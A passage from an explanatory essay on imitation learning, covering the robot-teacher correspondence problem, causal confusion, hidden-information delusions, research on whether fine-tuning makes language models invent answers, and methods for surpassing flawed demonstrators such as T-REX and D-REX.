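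This is good evidence against copying movements when small differences matter, but the task was convenient because, unlike folding laundry, it has a goal that is easy to state and physics that can be written in one line. Methods that infer the goal can also require a lot of computation. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020) notes that inverse reinforcement learning implicitly solves the correspondence problem, which behavioural cloning fails to do, but has to run reinforcement learning repeatedly as part of its calculation.

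### Ways to avoid the problem, and what they cost

The other approach is to change how the demonstration is made. Argall and colleagues distinguish two steps where a demonstration can go wrong. The *record mapping* goes from what the teacher experienced and did to what was recorded. The *embodiment mapping* goes from the recording to what the robot would sense and do. Either mapping can be direct, in which case the data need no conversion at that step.

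| Method | From teacher to recording | From recording to robot |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the robot by hand or by remote control | Direct | Direct |
| Shadowing, where the robot follows the teacher and records itself | Needs conversion | Direct |
| Sensors on the teacher's body | Direct | Needs conversion |
| Watching the teacher through a camera | Needs conversion | Needs conversion |

Moving the robot's arm by hand, or *kinesthetic teaching*, largely removes the problem because the robot records the movement of its own joints. The motors usually cancel out the arm's weight so it moves easily. Chernova and Thomaz add that teachers can feel the robot's limits. But a person can guide only a few joints at once, and Calinon notes that this often rules out fast movements. *Interactive Disambiguation for Behavior Tree Execution* (2022) points out that heavy robots are also difficult to move. The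 teacher has to be in the room, and the robot has to be safe to touch.

With remote control, the teacher can stay at a distance and use anything from a joystick to an exoskeleton, a frame worn on the body that transmits its movements. The recording again contains only movements the robot can make. But the teacher has to learn to operate an unfamiliar body, and a humanoid with dozens of joints is hard to control in detail. The teacher may also see things that the robot's cameras don't capture. Awkward controls may be one reason operators were slower than the trained robot in Physical Intelligence's cable experiment, although the company did not measure the effect of the controls separately.

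People move most naturally when they use their own bodies. Sensors or cameras can record their movements, and software then converts these into movements for the robot, a step engineers call *retargeting*. Chernova and Thomaz describe a sensor suit that recorded 35 *degrees of freedom*, or independent joint movements, and helped teach a humanoid with 30 degrees of freedom to drum, draw patterns and swing a tennis racket. Suits like this are accurate, but few people outside laboratories will wear one. Cameras are cheaper but give less precise data.

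Retargeting can be as simple as a table of numbers that specifies how much each of the teacher's joints contributes to each of the robot's. For example, a robot arm with three joints in place of a person's elbow might divide the elbow's bend equally among them. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2007), in *Correspondence Mapping Induced State and Action Metrics for Robotic Imitation*, showed that such tables can also express mirror images and partial matches. Other methods search for the robot posture closest to the teacher's or copy only some parts of the body. *DIRIGENt* (2025) also describes how to avoid matching joints altogether by altering video of a person to look like video of a robot.

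Hand movements are especially difficult to transfer. According to *Part IV: Learning and Transfer*, a chapter of an online survey of touch sensors for robot hands, a human hand has 27 degrees of freedom and a robot hand has between 7 and 22. Simply converting a person's joint angles to a robot's can therefore produce physically impossible movements. The difference in touch is far larger, with about 17,000 receptors in the human hand and no more than 17 sensors in the robot hands surveyed. A person may rely on touch to hold an egg safely, and converting her joint angles doesn't give the robot that information.

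Some demonstrations leave out the teacher's actions. Chernova and Thomaz mention work by Ratliff and colleagues in which a person drew a path on a map and the robot's planning software decided how to follow it. A robot can also track only the objects that a teacher moves and plan its own way to move them. In both cases, the robot reproduces the effect but chooses its own movements, so it needs a planner that can already find suitable ones.

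### Learning from many robots and from human hands

Engineers used to write the embodiment mapping by hand for each new robot, and researchers have tried to make machines learn it. *Correspondence learning between morphologically different robots via task demonstrations* (2023) paired a robot arm with a small mobile robot and had each move a cup. The mobile robot needed very different routes to move the cup in different directions, while the arm's movements changed much less. After training on both robots, the system needed only three points from one robot's movement on a new task to generate a movement for the other.

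Large models have extended this by training on many bodies at once. In 2023 Google DeepMind and a group of academic laboratories pooled recordings from 22 types of robot. On several robots with little data of their own, a model trained on the pool succeeded on average about 50% more often than the methods each laboratory had developed for its own machine. A larger model was also about three times as successful as its predecessor at skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings. Nobody had specified which joints matched across robots; the models learned to turn camera images and instructions into gripper movements, which can be described without reference to most of the differences between arms.

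Video of people is far more plentiful than recordings of robots, so some developers use it by treating a person as one more type of robot. They describe human hands and robot grippers in the same coordinates, train the model on the human recordings first, and then add a smaller number of robot recordings. Others pair a person's movement with a robot's movement on the same task and generate examples in between, so that the model can adapt gradually from one body to the other.

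*Part II: Human Data to Robot Policy*, a chapter of another online survey, reports results from a 2025 method by Park and colleagues that learns how the movements of human hands, robot hands and objects relate to one another. It succeeded 59% of the time overall, compared with 39% for a method that only matched fingertip positions. Including the object evidently helps, as the cup example suggests, but the better method still failed often.

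Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that adding recordings of people roughly doubled its model's performance in situations that only those recordings covered. The recordings helped little or not at all unless the model had first trained on a wide enough variety of scenes, tasks and robots. A network apparently has to train on many bodies doing similar things before it can use data from one more. Sunday Robotics instead reduces the physical difference by designing its robot's hand together with the glove that people wear to record demonstrations. This makes it much easier to convert the recordings into motions for that robot, but they fit other robots less well.

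### Does a language model have a different body?

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn wrote their definition for animals, robots and software. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) raises the question of how AI systems in general could solve the correspondence problem, including from only a few observations. Neither work develops the comparison for chatbots, so neither is evidence that language researchers took the idea from robotics. The idea is still useful for language models, as long as one keeps in mind how they differ from robots.

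The most obvious difference from robotics is that a language model and its human teacher both produce text. The model can reproduce a person's answer exactly, so it has no equivalent of a robot arm that is too short to copy a person's movement. Its abilities also come largely from human writing, whereas the shape of a robot's arm does not come from human demonstrations.

The mismatch is in how people and language models produce text. A person may think for an hour, look something up and delete two drafts before writing a short answer, but the training data contain only the answer. The model does roughly the same amount of computing for every token and can't stop to think before a difficult word unless it writes out its working. If someone multiplies 17 by 24 on scrap paper and then types "408", the model can easily repeat the answer but will find it hard to apply the demonstration to other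 numbers. For a model, a long written calculation that reaches the right result may be a better equivalent of what the person did than a short answer in the person's style. In terms of the cup example, the calculation matches the effect instead of the path.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn give the related example of children watching a teacher do subtraction. The children learn to solve similar problems by going through the same steps, even if they don't understand why the steps work. They can do this because the teacher shows the steps and not just the answers.

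A similar problem arises when a small model learns from a larger one. On-policy distillation is the closest equivalent to guiding a robot's arm by hand, because the training data contain only text that the student can produce.

People also have limits that the model lacks. Nobody can demonstrate reading a thousand pages in a minute and remembering every figure, or writing a program beyond their own skill. Cloning cannot teach a model these skills because there are no demonstrations to copy. People can sometimes recognise a good result that they could not have produced, which is one reason for training models on preferences. Robots can surpass their teachers too, as the one that learned to plug in a cable did, but only because it could practise and find out whether it had succeeded.

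The comparison is weakest for predicting failures. An engineer can measure a robot's arm and calculate, before any training, that the cup will stop 10 cm short. Developers have no such measurement for a language model, so they have to train and test it to find out which human habits it can't reproduce.

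## What happens when the learner cannot see what the teacher sees?

A learner with the same body as its teacher may still lack the same information. A demonstration records what the teacher did but not why. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the recording shows the pedestrian, the road, the dashboard and the braking. Behavioural cloning uses whatever in the picture best predicts the braking, which may not be the pedestrian. Sometimes the reason isn't in the picture at all, as when a driver brakes after hearing on the radio that the bridge ahead is closed.

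### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gave copying the wrong cue its name, *causal confusion*. The paper describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well. On the road, B drives well, but A brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the car is already braking.

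Some invented numbers show why the light is so tempting. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, the light shows what the driver was doing one frame earlier, and the driver presses or releases the brake once every ten seconds. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then right in 99 frames out of 100. It fails only in the frames where the driver changes her mind, and those are the ones that matter. A car that follows the rule never starts to brake. (The 1992 autopilot could have fallen into a similar trap by setting its thrust according to its airspeed.)

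De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: rocking a car out of a valley, controlling a hopping robot, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but also gave some of them the teacher's previous action. In the games, this appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. But those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the number played worse even though it predicted the teacher's actions better.

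The researchers had planted that number themselves. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues point to results by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's recent positions:

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
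| Without | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with more information again predicted better but drove worse. However, the number of collisions varied a lot, and the table alone can't prove that the network was copying its own past actions.

### Finding the real cause by experiment

Statistics on the recordings may not reveal which cue the teacher used. In the valley task, the planted cue was more closely related to the teacher's action than one of the two real causes was. Once the researchers took the previous situation and action into account, all three cues added almost no information. Somebody has to switch on the light and watch the driver to find out whether she responds to it.

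De Haan and colleagues' remedy, *targeted intervention*, does something similar with the learner:

1. Describe each situation by a list of separate factors. For Pong and Enduro, a second network compressed the screen into 30 numbers.
2. Train one policy to work with any subset of the factors, by hiding a random selection at each training step and telling the policy which ones are missing.
3. Choose a subset, let the policy attempt the task with it, and record the total reward.
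4. Use the results to estimate how much each factor helps, choose promising subsets more often, and repeat.

Thirty factors have about a billion possible subsets, but the learner has to try only a few of them because step 4 scores each factor separately. In the valley and hopping tasks, the learner identified the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number.

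Another version asks the teacher what to do in the situations where the subsets disagree most. It needed far fewer answers than DAgger, which took hundreds in the valley task and tens of thousands for the hopping robot to reach similar rewards. But this version failed on the Atari games, where only the game's own score worked well enough as a guide. The remedy needs factors that separate cleanly and either a reward or a teacher who can answer questions. Its inventors tested it only on simplified tasks.

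Later methods have fewer requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses only learners that repeat their previous action, and its method trains entirely on recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the state in which the system starts and use the results to decide which cues to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a cue that the teacher relied on.

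### Is the trouble really about causes?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. The network in the brake-light example can see both the pedestrian and the light, so nothing is hidden from it. With enough varied recordings and a flexible enough network, plain cloning would learn the right rule from the frames in which the two cues disagree. Spencer and colleagues regard the failure as another form of compounding errors, in which one wrong decision to brake turns on the light, which leads to the next wrong decision.

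This changes the remedy. Whether a learner needs a teacher on call depends, in their analysis, on two conditions:

| Can the learner represent the teacher's policy? | Do the demonstrations cover the situations the learner will reach? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not decisive | More demonstrations |
| No | Yes, at least occasionally | The same demonstrations and a simulator |
| No | No | A teacher who answers questions, as in DAgger |

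Spencer and colleagues suspect that the middle row is common in practice. Their method for it, ALICE, runs the learner in the simulator to see where it goes and then gives each recorded situation s the weight

w(s) = P_learner(s) / P_teacher(s),

where each P is the share of time spent in that situation. If the teacher spends 1% of the time stopped at a green light and the learner spends 20%, those recordings count twenty times as much. Using T, u and ε as in DAgger's guarantee, plain cloning can cost up to CuTε more than the teacher, where C is the largest of these weights (the older limit of T²ε still applies if it is lower). With accurate weights, the extra cost is at most uTε.

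Spencer and colleagues proved this but did not demonstrate it, because plain cloning left hardly any room for improvement on the standard tests. With 25 demonstrations, a cloned hopping robot scored 3,258 to its teacher's 3,554, and a cloned running robot slightly beat its teacher. They also repeated experiments in which other researchers, including de Haan's group, had reported poor cloning, and got reasonable results with better training and different networks. Some of the 2019 failures may therefore have come from weak training. They still agree with de Haan's group that if the teacher acts on something the learner really cannot observe, the learner can do badly even with unlimited recordings.

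### When a model takes its own guess as evidence

In the DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) studied this harder case. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The teacher knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on her choices, without being told where the prize is, opens each box half the time. Once it has opened box 1, the probability of a prize is still one half, but the model predicts one with certainty because the teacher found a prize every time she opened box 1 in the recordings.

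The frog would correct that mistake at once, but in a longer task the false belief can feed itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The teacher knows which machine is best. She plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model doesn't know, so it starts with a 20% belief in each machine. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its belief that machine 3 is the best should now be

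(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.08.

A model that simply continues the sequence also treats the choice of machine 3 as if the teacher had made it, and gets

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33.

The loss should have lowered the model's belief from 20% to 8%. Instead, the belief rises to 33%, because the model treats its own guess as expert advice. A second loss on the same machine raises the belief to 50%, and a third raises it to 67%.

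In one simulated run of 20 rounds, such a model played a poor machine 19 times and won five times. It settled on a poor machine in two of the three runs shown. A model that learned only from the results of its choices was playing the best machine most of the time by the end of each run.

For a language model, the hidden information is what the writer knew or intended. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. When the customer corrects it, the chatbot agrees that the menu has tacos. When the customer asks again, it says cheeseburgers, because it still treats its own earlier answer as evidence about the menu. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues later measured, although their addition task hid nothing from the model.

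The solution is for the model not to treat its own choices as evidence about the hidden fact, as in the first calculation. To train a model to do this, a teacher who knows the hidden fact has to say what she would have done in each situation the model reaches. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles DAgger, but they point out that a learner that can predict its teacher perfectly gains little from DAgger, while hidden information causes errors however good the learner is. They found no general way to do this training from recordings alone, because a recording can't show what would have happened after a choice the teacher didn't make. They expect the effect to be negligible when the conversation reveals most of what the writer knew.

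### Do demonstrations teach models to invent facts?

Alignment researchers were making a related argument about people who write example answers. In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Gao (2021) considers a person who knows more than the model that imitates her. She rarely needs to ask questions, so the model rarely asks any either. It guesses the information it lacks and acts as confidently as she did. Gao is especially worried that nothing in the answer shows that the model guessed.

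John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument widely known in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. The Decoder, a news site, reports his examples. In one, the fine-tuning data pair the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact from its earlier training, so it learns to state what it knows. In another, the question is the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the answer is "Solo". If the model has never encountered the film, it learns to produce a title whether or not it knows one. Neither a person nor a larger model writing the answers can avoid this, because neither knows what the model being trained knows.

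Schulman proposed to begin with demonstrations of how to express doubt and then use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to do so. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. To simplify, let these be 1, 0 and −c. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is better than nothing only if

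p > c/(1 + c).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and with no penalty the model should always guess. Cloning has no such threshold because it penalises any departure from the recorded answer.

Ordinary RLHF does not use such a score. Schulman noted that its reward model ranks answers without measuring how much better one is than another, and that people tend to approve of what sounds right. A reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the model made things up less after supervised fine-tuning than after RLHF. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. Either way, the results count against the idea that any kind of reinforcement learning will stop a model from making things up.

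### What the experiments found

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the first careful test, on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question 170 times, using ten prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

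The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped early. As it learned them, its other answers got worse, roughly in proportion to the number learned. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on questions the model had previously answered reliably fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end. Answers to unrelated kinds of question also got worse, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had learned a habit of answering without knowledge.

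They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know". Their figures for a half-and-half mixture work out as follows, per 100 test questions:

| Training answer for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Stopped early | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| The correct answer | Full | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36 | 22 | 41 |
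| "I don't know" | Full | 34 | 21 | 44 |

The model gave far fewer wrong answers, but also about seven fewer right ones if training stopped early. The training used no reinforcement learning, so demonstrations can teach a model to answer "I don't know" if somebody first identifies the questions it can't answer correctly. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 adopted the related precaution of matching fine-tuning examples to information the model had already learned.

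More recent work casts doubt on the explanation. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the damage in three newer models. In the main experiment, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. The researchers then taught models invented facts about places with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Facts about realistic names did more damage as their number grew, while even a million facts about codes did almost none. If the model were learning a general habit of making things up, both kinds should have done similar damage. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts already in the network, so learning about Bergadena makes the model get facts about Milan wrong.

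To reduce forgetting, the researchers saved a copy of the model after a first round of training on known facts, then penalised later versions for moving away from that copy's predictions. The 15-point loss shrank to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. On a more realistic set of 15,000 instructions and answers, the loss fell from 7.4 points to 1.7, and the answers were no worse in quality.

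This is strong evidence against Schulman's account of why models get known facts wrong, but much weaker evidence about his main concern, that models bluff when they don't know. Both experiments mostly scored questions the model could once answer, and a model might also learn to bluff about codes without bluffing about ordinary names. Other research that Gekhman and colleagues review supports Schulman more directly. It found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions the way its training examples responded to unfamiliar ones.

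Rewarding a learner for admitting ignorance also seems to work. *TruthRL*, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, rewards correct answers, penalises false ones and accepts "I don't know". It reduced wrong answers on several sets of factual questions.

Guessing was still common among language models in late 2025. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, all but three models were more likely to invent an answer than to give a correct one. According to its results page, the test subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and a refusal leaves the score unchanged. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and a model with more wrong answers than right ones would score higher by refusing every question. The test can't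 identify which part of a model's training leads it to guess.

### Borrowed or found again?

Schulman had links to robotics. He took his doctorate at Berkeley under Pieter Abbeel, according to the university's notice for the lecture. Abbeel had worked on learning from demonstration since at least 2004. In an interview with Kara Manke of Berkeley, Schulman discussed the appeal of towel-folding robots. He and Gao both described the problem as one of behavioural cloning, the roboticists' term.

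The argument looks more like a rediscovery. Gao's post mentions other kinds of imitation learning but cites no robotics paper on hidden information, and a reader added the link to Ortega's report. Gekhman and colleagues trace the idea to Schulman, Gao, Goldberg and other language researchers. Ortega and colleagues discuss DAgger but credit earlier work, including some of Ortega's own, with identifying the delusion.

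The remedy, that a chatbot should say "I don't know" when its confidence is low, also has an older counterpart in robotics. Chernova and Veloso's 2009 robot stopped and asked for a demonstration when its confidence was low. The robot already had a measure of that confidence, whereas Gekhman and colleagues had to query their model more than 15 million times to find out which questions it could answer.

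## Can a learner do better than a flawed teacher?

DAgger and most of the other remedies described so far treat the teacher's action as correct, but real teachers make mistakes. In their 2009 survey, Argall and colleagues discussed the faults that leave a robot with poor examples. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, summarise these as undemonstrated states, ambiguous demonstrations and unsuccessful demonstrations. A gardener teaching a robot arm to pick unhealthy plants out of a tray may never show it the back row, may reach for the same plant from the left one time and from the right the next, or may drop a plant.

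Sena and Howard attribute much of this to teachers not knowing what the robot has learned. The gardener watches a few attempts, guesses what the robot can do, and chooses her next demonstration based on that guess. In two experiments, with 30 and 36 people, feedback and guidance made teaching about 169% to 180% more efficient than it was without guidance. Such guidance can fill gaps in the examples, but it helps less when the teacher can't do the task well.

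Kaiser, Friedrich and Dillmann considered flawed teachers in a 1995 paper, "Obtaining good performance from a bad teacher". They distinguished unnecessary actions from wrong ones, and also considered actions that make sense only to someone who knows something the robot can't perceive. In their group's approach, the robot learns a skill from a demonstration, applies it, and then adapts it according to how well it worked.

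*Human-Robot-Communication and Machine Learning* (Klingspor, Demiris and Kaiser, 1997) describes a person using a robot's gripper to press on a workpiece with a constant force of 10 newtons. The robot trained on the recording pressed with about 9 newtons because the demonstration was off, and it needed further adaptation on the same workpiece to correct the error. How much such adaptation can improve a skill depends on the feedback. A simple "good" or "no good" at the end of each attempt can make the skill safer and more widely applicable, but only a detailed score or a target path can make it optimal.

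They also report a simulated pole-balancing task in which the human teachers were nearly useless. People could keep the pole up but never brought the cart to rest in the middle. Learning from their attempts produced huge descriptions and poor performance, while learning from hand-written controllers that only roughly worked was straightforward. A consistent but mediocre teacher may be better than an erratic one.

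### What averaging removes, and what it keeps

Suppose that the person pressing on the workpiece averages 9 newtons instead of 10, and that her force also varies at random around 9 with a standard deviation of 2. Her average squared error is then 1² + 2² = 5, where the 1 comes from her constant offset and the 2 from her unsteadiness. A learner that averages n independent readings and presses with the result has an expected squared error of

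1 + 4/n.

With four readings the error is 2, and with a hundred it is 1.04, which makes the learner much better than its teacher. The cloned autopilot came to fly more smoothly than the pilots in the same way. But more readings can't bring the error below 1, because every reading has the same offset and the learner can't detect it from the data.

The same thing happens with choices. Imagine a maze with ten junctions and two ways to turn at each. The teacher turns correctly 70% of the time at nine of them and 40% of the time at the tenth, so she gets 6.7 right on average. A learner that always makes her most common choice at each junction gets nine right. But it always gets the tenth wrong, so it never reaches the exit, whereas she reaches it about once in 62 attempts.

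*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed this effect in chess. The researchers trained a language-style model on games by players rated no higher than 1,000. When the model mostly chose its most probable moves, it played at about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers attributed this to a lack of variety in those players' games, since averaging helps most when different people make different mistakes.

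It can also do harm, when there are several good ways to do something. Rahmatizadeh, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2018), in *From Virtual Demonstration to Real-World Manipulation Using LSTM and MDN*, had a robot push a box into a marked area. To move the box diagonally, one can push the short side first and then the long side, or the other way round. The average of the two is a push on the corner, which sends the box somewhere unpredictable. They compared networks that predict a single average movement with networks that predict several possible movements, each with a probability, and pick one. They also tried both with and without a memory of earlier steps. The success rates over 20 simulated attempts were:

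| Network | Put a box on a shelf | Push a box into place |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement, no memory | 0% | 0% |
| Average movement, with memory | 85% | 0% |
| Several possible movements, no memory | 95% | 15% |
| Several possible movements, with memory | 100% | 95% |

### The flight the pilot meant to fly

Averaging whole movements is harder because people vary their timing. Suppose a helicopter pilot flies the same climb twice and peaks at 40 metres both times. The first flight peaks at three seconds and has dropped to 30 metres by four seconds, while the second is still at 30 metres at three seconds and peaks at four. The average of the two recordings is 35 metres at both moments, so its peak is lower than in either flight.

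Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) solved this for a remote-controlled helicopter in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*. An expert pilot flew each aerobatic manoeuvre several times, never perfectly. The researchers assumed that behind the flights lay one intended path, z, which nobody had recorded. What the computer recorded at step j of a flight was

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + error,

where τ(j) is the point on the intended path that the pilot had reached by then. Neither z nor τ is known, so the method alternates between them:

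1. Start with a rough guess at how the flights line up in time.
2. Estimate the intended path from the lined-up flights, using a simple model of how a helicopter moves to rule out impossible jumps.
3. Stretch or compress each flight in time so that it fits the estimated path as well as possible.
4. Update the estimates of how large the errors are, and repeat from step 2 until little changes.

This removes mistakes that differ from flight to flight. Mistakes the pilot made every time can't be corrected from the demonstrations alone, so the researchers added what they knew about the manoeuvre. For example, they could specify that a helicopter flipping in place should stay in place, even if it drifted in every demonstration.

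The researchers also used the lined-up flights to correct the model of flight at each point along the path. A helicopter in a violent manoeuvre stirs up air in ways that a general model predicts badly, but the air behaves similarly each time the helicopter reaches the same point. A planning program then used the corrected model to work out the controls. In every case, the helicopter flew better than the pilot had in the demonstrations. It performed the first autonomous "tic-tocs", in which a helicopter swings like the pendulum of a clock, and a complete airshow.

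This is one of the clearest cases of a machine surpassing its teacher, but the method relies on the teacher aiming at the same path each time. It doesn't help when the teacher doesn't know what a good performance looks like, or when there are many good ways to perform.

### Learning from a ranking

People can often tell which of two attempts was better even if both were bad. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used this ability in T-REX, a method they introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Earlier methods usually looked for a reward function under which the demonstrations appear nearly optimal, which limits the learner to the demonstrator's level. T-REX looks for one that explains why some demonstrations rank above others.

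A network gives every situation a score, and the scores in a demonstration add up to a total. If the totals for demonstrations i and j are Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the method takes the probability that j is the better one to be

exp(Rⱼ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)].

Training adjusts the network so that this probability is high whenever j ranks above i. For example, if i totals 1 and j totals 3, j has an 88% chance of being better. Scoring everything zero would make any demonstration look optimal, but it would also predict 50% for every pair, so training moves the network away from it. The method compares short random clips from the demonstrations to get more examples out of only a few of them. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximize the score. If the network has correctly learned that better demonstrations get further down the track, the policy can go further than any of them.

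In most of the tests, the "demonstrator" was a partly trained program, and the researchers ranked its attempts by their true scores. These are some of the results from Atari games:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX average |
|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and in four it more than doubled the demonstration's score. It scored zero in the eighth, Hero, which shows the danger of the approach. The policy is trained to maximize a learned score, and nothing guarantees that this score still reflects good play in situations that no demonstration reached.

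Ranking demonstrations can be tedious, and some recordings come without ranks. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX could also learn from a novice's successive attempts by assuming that later ones were generally better. In a follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced D-REX, which produces its own ranking. It clones the demonstrator, runs the clone with increasing random noise in its actions, and ranks the noisier runs lower. Whatever becomes rarer as the noise grows is probably something the demonstrator wanted. D-REX outperformed the demonstrations in most tests on simulated robots and Atari games, though not in Pong.

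The D-REX paper also proves a condition for success, for reward functions that are weighted sums of features. The learner is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator if

J(best) − J(demonstrator) > d + 2e/(1 − γ),

where J is the expected total reward, e the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, γ the discount on later rewards, and d a measure of how far the learner's behaviour still is from ideal. With γ = 0.99 and an error of at most 0.01, the last term is 2. The demonstrator therefore has to fall short of the best possible total by more than 2 points, plus d. A bad teacher is easier to surpass than a good one, provided that the learner can work out what the teacher was attempting.

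*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions the assumption that more noise always makes performance worse, since this may not hold in more complex tasks. For example, a bit of noise might free a clone that is stuck against an obstacle, like the cloned Mario. The paper also points out that both methods learn a fixed reward before the policy starts exploring, so the policy can reach situations the reward was never trained on.

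With T-REX, learning from demonstration borrowed from alignment, the reverse of the usual direction. T-REX uses the same ranking formula as the reward models in RLHF, and Brown and colleagues say their work builds on a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. That paper, a founding work of preference-based alignment, describes training programs to play Atari games from people's comparisons of short clips.

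### Should one throw away the bad demonstrations?

A simpler remedy is to train only on the best examples. Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023) tested this in *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, using simulator flights by 25 amateurs who each flew aerobatic manoeuvres of three kinds. The researchers scored about 150 to 160 flights of each manoeuvre for faults such as drifting off course or rolling too far, then trained autopilots on all the flights or on the best 90%, 75% or 60%.

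For one manoeuvre, training on the best 90% of the human flights worked best, and four of that autopilot's five test flights scored among the top quarter of the human ones. For another, the best 75% worked best. For the third, the autopilot trained on the best 60% scored highest, but it started the manoeuvre only at close to 200 knots, although 140 was enough, so the researchers preferred the 75% version. With only five test flights per autopilot, the exact percentages mean little, but the trade-off makes sense because discarding bad flights also discards variety.

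Other researchers keep failures on purpose. Rahmatizadeh and colleagues kept every demonstration in which the user dropped the box, missed it or bumped into the shelf, including some that never succeeded. In most of these, the user tried again. The trained robot also tried again after its mistakes. When the researchers moved the controller from the simulation to a real arm with a different gripper, it succeeded in 80% of attempts at the shelf task and 60% at the pushing task. They argue that the robot would rarely have finished without correcting itself. This is plausible, and learning to recover from mistakes would also address compounding errors, but they didn't train a robot on clean demonstrations for comparison.

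A failure without a recovery is useful only if the learner can identify it as a failure. Grollman and Billard showed in 2011 that a robot can learn a task from people who never manage it. Someone first had to sort the attempts into those that overshot and those that undershot, and the robot then explored between them. Physical Intelligence's quality labels similarly let its π0.7 model train on poor attempts without imitating them when deployed.

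The best-known measurement of how much demonstration quality matters is the robomimic study, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). It compared 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator with 300 from six operators of mixed skill. When the task was fitting a square nut over a peg, plain behavioural cloning succeeded about 79% of the time with the single operator's data and 53% with the larger, mixed set. A network with a memory of earlier steps dropped only from 84% to 78%. On an easier task, moving a can, the same network reached 100% with either set. So the damage from mixed data depended heavily on the learner and the task. The six operators also differed in style, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of bad technique from that of variety.

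A demonstration that succeeded for the teacher can still be a bad one for the learner to copy. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, note that even people struggle to spot an unreliable strategy, since a careless grasp may look fine on the one occasion when it works. Their method trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it, trains a classifier to tell the successful runs from the failed ones, and uses the classifier to remove demonstrations that resemble the failures. Retraining on the rest raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points.

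### Who writes the examples for a chat model?

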